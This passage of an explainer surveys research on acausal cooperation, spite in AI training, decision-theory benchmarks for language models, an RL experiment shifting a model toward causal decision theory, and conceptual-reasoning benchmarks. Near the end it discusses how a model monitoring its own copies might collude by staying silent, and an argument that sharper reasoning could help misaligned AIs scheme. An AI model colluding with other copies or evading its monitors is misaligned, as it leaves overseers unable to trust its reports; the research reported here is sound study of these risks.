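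Martín Soto's *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (2024) models the question more systematically. It treats a civilisation's choice of one kind of work as evidence that other civilisations choose it too and neglect the alternatives. The model has three kinds of work, and each unit of evidence for one counts as half a unit against each of the other two. The trade-off with alignment is therefore larger than it looks locally, because a civilisation that works on cooperation instead of alignment has evidence that others do the same. Small correlations did not dominate the results but were often decisive. In more complex versions, which the post does not set out, Soto found cooperation work competitive with alignment under fairly wide uncertainty, though strong opinions about some inputs could change that drastically. Soto also doubted whether one civilisation's choice is informative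 enough to count as evidence at all.

### Other goals for AI besides human control

A week after the explainer, Nguyen published *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024), a list of ways to improve the future other than keeping AI under human control. Her best guess was that influencing worlds where humans lose control matters less than influencing worlds where they keep it, though she called this guess historically very unstable. Some of her proposals draw on acausal cooperation, while others would make sense without it.

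The first is to make AI systems careful about information that can destroy cooperation. Nguyen's example is risk pooling (the figures here are added). Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100 and an independent 50% chance of losing it all. If they agree beforehand to share whatever is left, each still expects $50 but is less likely to end up with nothing. Now suppose Alice finds out before they agree whether she will lose her money. She accepts the deal only if she will, and Bob's expected $50 then falls to $25. If Bob knows that she has found out, he should refuse whenever she accepts, so they lose a deal that would have helped them both.

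In ordinary life, Alice might look without Bob finding out. Nguyen thinks that agents who cooperate acausally would find such cheating very hard to hide, but she leaves her reasons out of the post. If she is right, people with access to a superhuman AI could ruin their chances of cooperating by asking it too much too soon. An updateless Alice could avoid the problem by following the policy she would have chosen before she looked. Nguyen finds it somewhat plausible that true information never harms a rational agent of this sort, but she isn't convinced enough to rely on it.

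She would also like to make AIs better at reasoning about decision theory, rather than push them toward a particular theory, because people don't know which theory is correct, or whether any is. Steering an AI toward a view is probably easiest technically, but she treats it as a possible last resort. This preference is in tension with the FAQ's advice to try hard to ensure that powerful AIs engage in ECL, because a competent AI might conclude that ECL is a mistake. Nguyen tends to believe that more acausal cooperation is good whether or not humans control the AI, but she is unsure whether making an uncontrolled AI wiser would be good or bad.

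A second proposal is to give AIs less *fussy* preferences, roughly ones that are easier to satisfy. One way is to make extra resources matter less to an AI the more it already has. Suppose an AI can accept half of some territory or fight for all of it with a 60% chance of winning, and gets nothing if it loses. If its satisfaction is proportional to the territory it holds, it prefers to fight. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of the territory, then half is worth about 0.71 times as much to it as the whole, and fighting is worth 0.6 times as much, so it accepts half.

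Fussiness has several possible definitions, and they can conflict. An AI that cares only about its own surroundings is unfussy in one sense, since almost nothing far away can frustrate it. But distant agents can't do anything for it either, so it has no reason to take part in ECL. To cooperate across large distances, an AI should care about the universe at large and be easy to please. Nguyen credits Bostrom with a similar idea, *value porosity*. She suggests measuring the risk preferences of current models and testing whether prompting or fine-tuning changes them in a way that generalises. She expects such simple interventions to fail more often than not, but thinks they may take little enough effort to be worth trying.

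Oesterheld proposed *surrogate goals* to limit the damage when bargaining fails. Suppose an AI protects a human colony, and a rival threatens to destroy the colony unless the AI gives up some territory. The AI's designers could also have given it the goal of protecting a worthless object, and made it respond to threats against the object exactly as it would to threats against the colony. The rival can then threaten the object instead and expect the same concessions. If talks fail and the rival carries out its threat, it destroys the object and the colony survives.

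The rival must believe that the AI will respond to threats against the object as it would to threats against the colony. If the AI conceded less to protect the object, the rival would go back to threatening the colony. If it conceded more, the AI would lose territory it could have kept. Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Nguyen thinks these are most valuable when humans control the AI, because whoever adopts one receives much of the benefit. They may also be urgent, since agents could make commitments before anyone has thought the problem through.

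### The separate case for weighing s-risk more heavily

Nguyen argued for giving more weight to s-risk in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* (2024), published eleven days before the explainer. None of her three arguments depends on ECL, so someone who accepts causal decision theory and thinks the universe is small could accept them all.

Her main argument is about people who think the best things in life are complex mixtures of friendship, meaning, love and beauty, but that extreme pain is simple. Complex things probably take more energy to produce, so a given amount of energy could create more suffering than value, and the worst futures could be much worse than the best futures are good. Lukas Gloor, an s-risk researcher, added that many people want a utopia to include real relationships with independent minds, which limits how densely anyone could pack value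 into it, while a dystopia can be terrible even if it is repetitive and solitary.

Another commenter objected that good things have equally complex opposites, such as hostility as the opposite of friendship. That is true, but the argument depends only on there being one simple thing that is extremely bad and no equally simple thing that is as good as that thing is bad. People who think pure pleasure is as good as agony is bad can reject the argument.

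The second argument is from moral uncertainty. Nguyen finds that people often think the best happiness and the worst suffering are probably equal in magnitude, but that if they differ, the suffering is greater. Someone who sees an 80% chance that they are equal and a 20% chance that the suffering is ten times as great should, on average, count the worst suffering as 2.8 times as bad as the best happiness is good.

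Nguyen feels less strongly about the third argument, which concerns people who care about satisfying preferences. If satisfying a new preference counts as a gain, it might be ideal to create huge numbers of people who crave green cubes and then give them green cubes. Nguyen finds that bizarre, but creating such people and denying them the cubes does seem bad. One response is *anti-frustrationism*, the view that future people's unsatisfied preferences make an outcome worse but their satisfied preferences don't make it better.

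A reader called River pointed out that expected happiness and expected suffering matter, rather than the best and worst possible cases. If the worst future is ten times as bad as the best is good, but the best is a hundred times as likely, the best still counts for more in expectation. Nguyen agreed that she had been "just speaking about the range". She had meant to answer people who dismiss s-risk because they think good and bad outcomes are symmetrical, and had already said that her arguments did not settle whether to work on it. Her arguments do refute that symmetry for anyone who accepts the premises, but the priority of s-risk also depends on how likely such futures are.

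Finnveden thinks ECL gives people who focus on preventing suffering and people who focus on creating good futures a reason to help one another. He tentatively estimates that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, which would mean giving those people's values at least 10% as much weight as his own. On this argument, someone who cares only about suffering should give more weight to good futures, so ECL doesn't always favour work on s-risk.

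Finnveden also considers the possibility that concern about suffering is more common across the universe than any particular vision of a good future. If ten times as many agents share our concern about suffering as share our ideals, but our choices correlate half as strongly with theirs, work against suffering becomes five times as valuable as before. He says he has thought about this less than about ECL's other implications. The argument starts from the same contrast between complex value and simple suffering as Nguyen's first argument, but it also depends on ECL being correct.

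### Spite in AI systems

CLR studied spite, a trait that could lead to very bad outcomes if alignment fails. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton define an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. This includes general malice, vengefulness and hostility toward particular groups, but not punishing others only to deter them.

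Spite can make peaceful settlements harder to reach. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 40 units and give the other 60 to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning. Without spite, each expects 30 units from war, so both would accept any split that gives each of them at least 30. If each also counts a unit for its rival as half a unit lost, each will hold out for at least 43. An even split still suits both, but there are far fewer acceptable splits, and neither side knows exactly what the other will accept. A spiteful AI might also harm others as an end in itself, even without a dispute.

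Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- *Commitment.* An AI that seems willing to bear heavy losses in a conflict may get more concessions, so training may favour a motive that makes it willing.
- *Competition.* If developers select the agent with the highest score relative to others, harming its rivals is a direct way to win.
- *Imitation.* An AI may learn from people who retaliate even when it does them no good.
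- *Faulty generalisation.* An AI may extend a useful habit of punishment too far. If a threat of endless punishment keeps every agent in line during training, no agent ever carries it out, and training never corrects its severity.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists conflict as one of three main ways groups of AI systems can fail, and selection pressures as one of seven underlying risk factors.

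The proposed remedies follow from these mechanisms. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others, judge them on absolute instead of relative performance, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filter vindictive examples out of human data. They could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it when it appears. They would first need a way to tell spite from justified punishment, since an AI that never punishes anyone can't deter aggression.

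This is also how the remedies could backfire. If rivals know that an AI is less spiteful, they may offer it worse deals, which would be a loss for us if the AI shares human values. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know how developers trained the AI or may have already fixed their own policies. They also expect the remedies to matter most when alignment has failed, in which case the exploited AI would not be serving us anyway. They judge the work moderately more likely to help than to harm. Tests for cruelty could also spread descriptions of it, which later models might learn from.

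More basically, developers who have failed to align an AI may be unable to influence its other motives. If early habits shape an AI's final goals, developers must predict which habits training will produce and what goals those habits will lead to. If early habits don't matter, the choice of training objective might still help, but only if the AI adopts that objective instead of pretending to. Macé and colleagues were not confident that reducing spite in misaligned AIs is possible, but they thought some interventions might require few enough resources to justify continued work.

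Nguyen endorses this research and proposes an experiment in which researchers would show a language model examples of punishments that people consider just, then test whether it recommends extreme and unreasonable ones. She gives a cherry-picked example in which GPT-4 once recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for a resurrected Hitler. One such answer can't show whether a model values suffering or has merely applied a principle of proportional punishment to an absurd extreme. The experiment would need to vary the crimes and check whether the model still recommends punishment when it would deter nobody.

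In a comment on Nguyen's post, the researcher David Althaus asked why she singled out spite, since malevolent traits tend to occur together in humans. DiGiovanni replied that researchers had studied spite more, and that it seemed clearer which kinds of training would encourage it. *What is malevolence?* (2024), a report with Althaus and Nguyen among its three main contributors, defines malevolence more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue others' well-being or to fail to value it. The report is mainly about people who might gain power over advanced AI, but it also discusses whether research on human malevolence could help prevent similar dispositions in AIs. It includes a survey result relevant to the risk of imitation, in which over 16% of more than 37,000 people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too.

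## Measuring how language models reason about decision theory

Nguyen's proposals for AI design assume that developers can still influence how later systems reason about decision theory. With Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, she turned to experiments to learn how models reason about it now and what changes their views. The three sought money for this "acausal safety" work on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. Their proposal seems to date from the first half of 2025, since they describe a December 2024 dataset as recent.

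### Why the starting point might matter

The main concern in the proposal is that AI systems will lean toward causal decision theory (CDT) for bad reasons. Most multi-agent reinforcement learning produces CDT-like behaviour, and traditional game theory implicitly assumes CDT. A company that gives decision theory little thought could therefore train its models toward CDT by accident.

More intelligence might not correct the mistake. An agent that shapes its successors judges the options by its own decision theory, so a CDT agent will want successors that reason much as it does. The successors' theory, known as *son-of-CDT*, allows for commitments to future copies but not for ECL with agents who already exist. Nguyen and her colleagues acknowledge that agents with other decision theories would preserve them in the same way. The argument therefore gives no special reason to fear CDT, but it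 does mean that an AI's initial decision theory matters more.

Early models might also shape what people believe about decision theory. Few people have firm views on it, and asking a language model is much easier than finding an expert. If models favour CDT and persuade their users, those users may build later models that favour it too. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires people to take advice on an obscure subject and then act on it when they build AI.

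According to the proposal, this reasoning also matters in everyday use, because a model that recommends something to one user is probably recommending it to many others. The model should therefore take into account whether its advice would still be good if every copy gave it. For example, a quiet road is no longer a good shortcut if ten thousand drivers are sent down it.

Manifund approved the project. About six months later, Nguyen reported that the team's funding was still unsettled and that they had not yet drawn the grant, which they still planned to spend on Cooper's salary.

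### Separating competence from attitude

Nguyen announced the December 2024 dataset on LessWrong. She, Oesterheld and Cooper built it to study Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do or what a predictor predicted. It is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld.

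Of these, 407 test competence and have objectively correct answers. One might ask what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in a given case, which a convinced supporter of causal decision theory (CDT) should be able to answer as well as anyone. The other 130 test attitude, for example by asking what the model itself would choose. One of them cites a 2013 survey in which LessWrong users favoured taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem by about nine to one, then asks whether, given this result, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT.

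The benchmark's makers found early on that models with higher competence scores also tended to favour EDT, but models have since changed a great deal. Random guessing gets 40% of the competence questions right, and by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so these questions barely distinguish the best models any more. The attitude questions remain useful, but they mostly cannot separate EDT from functional or updateless decision theory, because all three theories tend to recommend the same answers. A high EDT score therefore shows that a model's answers go against CDT, but shows little about which rival theory they fit best.

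### Claude, GPT and the trend away from CDT

In August 2026, Nguyen and her collaborators reported that competence on DTBench and disfavouring CDT were almost perfectly correlated in Anthropic's Claude models, much more so than in OpenAI's GPT models. They also compared the models' attitude scores with their release dates and with TextArena, a separate measure of capability.

| Correlation of disfavouring CDT with | Anthropic models | OpenAI models |
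|---|---|---|
| DTBench competence | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

Across models from all companies, the correlation with DTBench competence was about 0.8, and excluding Anthropic's models barely lowered it. The general tendency therefore extends beyond Claude, but the near-perfect fit is specific to Claude.

The link could be a by-product of how the test measures competence. Perhaps all models lean equally toward EDT, and stronger ones just make fewer mistakes when they apply it. The dataset's creators checked this by comparing competence and attitude questions about the same scenario. If mistakes were the whole explanation, overall competence wouldn't help predict a model's attitude once you knew how well it understood the scenario, but it did. The TextArena result is also evidence against this explanation, since that measure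 doesn't depend on DTBench's questions.

Training data is harder to rule out. Readers of the August post suggested that Anthropic might train more on LessWrong, where CDT is unpopular, or on text influenced by it, and that other companies might then train on Claude's outputs. When researchers ask models directly which theory they prefer, the models tend to name functional or updateless decision theory over EDT. This fits the suggestion, because LessWrong's users discuss those theories most favourably. Newer Claude models are also both more capable and more opposed to CDT, but anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next would also correlate with that opposition.

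Deference to philosophers may also affect the models' answers. One reader tested models with and without an instruction to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem without the instruction and only the closed box with it. Nguyen has suggested that Claude may instead be predicting what Anthropic wants, which this test doesn't address directly. Either way, an answer that one instruction can reverse is weak evidence of a settled view. The trend is not evidence that better reasoners reject CDT because CDT is wrong.

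### Training a model to defect

The proposal had outlined an experiment in which researchers would train language models on multi-agent games against themselves, then check whether the models' stated opinions on decision theory had changed. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes a version of it, for which Oesterheld and Cooper gave input. (RL is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well.)

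The experimenters used Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, and wrote 32 prompts that resembled the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one prompt, two market vendors must each hold their price or slash it. Both vendors are instances of the same model reading the same instructions. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

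For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperating answer faces seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07 points, while each defecting answer faces eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages about 1.07. The gap is the same for any mixed group, so training keeps pushing toward defection, even though the answers would earn 1 point each if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

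The update rule compares answers while holding everyone else's choice fixed, as the causal argument for defecting does. Researchers already expected such training to produce defection, but they did not know whether it would also change the model's answers to abstract questions about philosophy.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. On the question about the LessWrong survey, the share of answers favouring CDT rose from about 12% to 25%.

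The change also depended on the question's wording. Before training, Kimi never answered that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it gave that answer in 18 of 20 trials. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training. Mentioning LessWrong seems to have been enough to bring back the case for cooperation.

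Some readers argued that functional decision theory might also recommend defecting in this set-up, in which case a model could learn to defect without learning CDT. The experimenters' measurements of stated opinion partly address this objection, but Kimi may only have learned to associate defection with the name of the theory that usually recommends it.

The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the training to produce it with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that any company trains its models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary multi-agent training might push models toward CDT weakly and unevenly, though developers might do far more of it. Developers could also reward a whole team of models for its joint result, which would favour cooperation. One commenter thought companies would do this anyway, because they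 need their AIs to work well together. Another replied that son-of-CDT would meet that need without making a model any more open to ideas like ECL.

The experiment therefore supports the mechanism in the proposal but not yet the forecast, since released models have been moving away from CDT. One commenter who helped develop DTBench thought this showed that AI companies were not yet doing much of the relevant kind of training. That could be right, in which case the forecast is still untested.

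### From decision theory to conceptual reasoning

By the time of the funding update, Nguyen's team had shifted much of its effort to *conceptual reasoning*, which is reasoning about questions with no accessible answer key and no agreed method for answering them. Philosophy is the standard example, and research on acausal cooperation is largely conceptual reasoning. The team wanted AI assistants that could help with such research as early as possible, and expected the rest of AI safety to benefit too.

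Training usually needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones, and these subjects lack one. The team therefore rated individual arguments instead of conclusions, because people who disagree about whether CDT is right may still agree that a particular objection to it rests on a mistake.

They released a first version in November 2025, announcing it in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. Each item has a position, a critique of it, and expert ratings of the critique on seven criteria. A critique can score high on some criteria and low on others. For instance, it may be correct but not central if it refutes a remark the position doesn't need. The team had rated over 1,000 critiques and offered to share about half with researchers it could easily vet. Cooper did the vast majority of the rating, which took from several minutes to over half an hour per critique.

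A follow-up, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, describes a language model fine-tuned on these ratings. Its scores for unseen critiques were closer to the experts' than the original model's were. Most of the gain came from recognising poor critiques, often ones written by models. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just learned to recognise a style.

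Expert ratings are slow to produce, so Oesterheld looked for a faster measure. In *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, which Nguyen reposted in June 2026, he tested whether models that judge arguments well also give similar ratings to the same argument in different words. He used 398 reworded critiques and sampled each rating 20 to 40 times. For each pair of wordings, he estimated the squared difference between a model's average ratings, then divided it by how much the model's ratings varied over the whole dataset. Without this division, a model could look consistent by rating everything about the same.

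Across 32 models, Oesterheld found a correlation of 0.38 between inconsistency and poor judgement, which fell to 0.19 when he included one extreme outlier. A reader pointed out that consistency also rises with general ability, which could explain the link. Oesterheld's second test mostly avoids that problem because it used a single model, GPT-5 Nano, with 116 combinations of prompt and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). The correlation was 0.24, so differences in consistency accounted for about 6% of the variation in judgement. A similar test with Claude Haiku 3 found almost no correlation, though Anthropic retired the model before he could finish collecting data.

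A weak correlation could still be useful, because consistency checks are easy to produce in large numbers. But it doesn't show that *training* a model to be consistent would make it better at philosophy, since the model could learn to repeat a bad judgement reliably.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined three benchmarks into a single score:

- *LMCA* (60% of the index) is the enlarged dataset of rated critiques, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. Epoch AI reports that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.
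- *ACCoRD* (20%) tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences fit together. A model should not, for example, think it likelier that two claims are both true than that the first one is. The index uses 567 constraints that the team checked by hand.
- *DTBench* (20%) contributes its competence questions but not its attitude questions, so a model gains nothing by favouring one decision theory.

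A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. The experts' own ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would probably get only about 85 on LMCA, which puts the realistic ceiling for the whole index at 91. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. DTBench can contribute little to any further rise, because Fable 5's 98% is about 97 on a scale where guessing counts as 0, and a perfect result would add less than one point to its index score.

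LMCA therefore largely decides the ranking, and it depends heavily on one person's judgement. Cooper rated all but 16 of its arguments. Four to six people independently rated a subset of about 50, and they agreed with each other more than they agreed with models. But most of the known raters, including Nguyen, Oesterheld, Gloor and Finnveden, also work on the questions this field studies. They may agree partly because they share a sense of what makes a good argument. A philosopher from another tradition might rate some critiques differently, and a model that agreed with that philosopher would lose points.

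Nguyen continued to make the case for this work in September 2026 with *Perspectives in favour of improving conceptual reasoning capabilities*. Cooper and colleagues describe the central hope that AI systems will do much of the work of reducing AI risk. Once these systems can do that work as well as human experts, they may produce far more of it than people could unaided. So it would matter a great deal whether they reach that point before or after AI acquires its most dangerous abilities, and better conceptual reasoning might help them reach it sooner.

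### Could the work do harm?

Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project through Manifund, worried that the team might make no progress because the subject was so difficult. He also called the work "sign uncertain", meaning that progress might be harmful. He funded it anyway because he trusted the team to be careful about the trade-offs, and he later gave the project the rest of his budget for such grants.

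His comment doesn't say what the harm might be, but the discussion of the Kimi experiment suggests one possibility. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that follows CDT will report misconduct if reporting serves its own goals. A monitor that follows EDT may see its silence as evidence that other copies will stay silent about *its* misconduct, which gives it a reason to collude. One commenter therefore counted reinforcement learning's tendency to push models toward CDT among its few features that make AI safer by default.

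Nguyen and her colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that companies may want to train some systems toward CDT to make them easier to control, and think this could be compatible with their aims if it is limited to specific systems. This approach is sensible for a dedicated monitor, but it relies on the training not spreading to other models or to the beliefs of the people those models advise. Larsen's worry also still applies to the more general systems, which may be the ones most worth controlling.

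A newer objection applies to conceptual reasoning as a whole. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (2026), the LessWrong user williawa argues that current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of why they don't scheme. A model that can think clearly about its goals and situation might turn scattered bad tendencies into a coherent plan. Advocates of the work acknowledge this danger and consider it more important than any effect on the speed of AI progress, but they expect better conceptual reasoning to help safety research more than it helps scheming. A rising index score can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect models to improve and disagree about the effects.

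The objection from exploitation would apply even if nobody doubted that cooperation is good. Tim Chan, whose *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) had studied prediction between agents that cannot communicate, pointed out in a comment on other researchers' work that a willingness to cooperate is not enough. A model that expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with models that don't, and he saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

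In the explainer's button game, a model can lose money by misjudging its opponent. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the opponent will cooperate if the model does, and a 10% chance if the model doesn't. Its expected payoff is $1.80 from cooperating and $1.20 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the opponent in fact always defects, the model gets nothing instead of $1, and the opponent gets $3. The model applied EDT's rule correctly, but to a bad forecast. In practice the forecast may be the hard part, and a CDT agent doesn't need one in this game.

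DTBench doesn't test that skill. Its competence questions concern accurate predictors and near-copies, so a model can answer nearly all of them correctly and still badly misjudge a model from another company. Nguyen and her colleagues want AI systems to be harder to exploit as well as more cooperative, and Chan's objection suggests that they would have to measure prediction too. Better prediction would also help models collude with one another, which again raises Larsen's question of whether progress is good.
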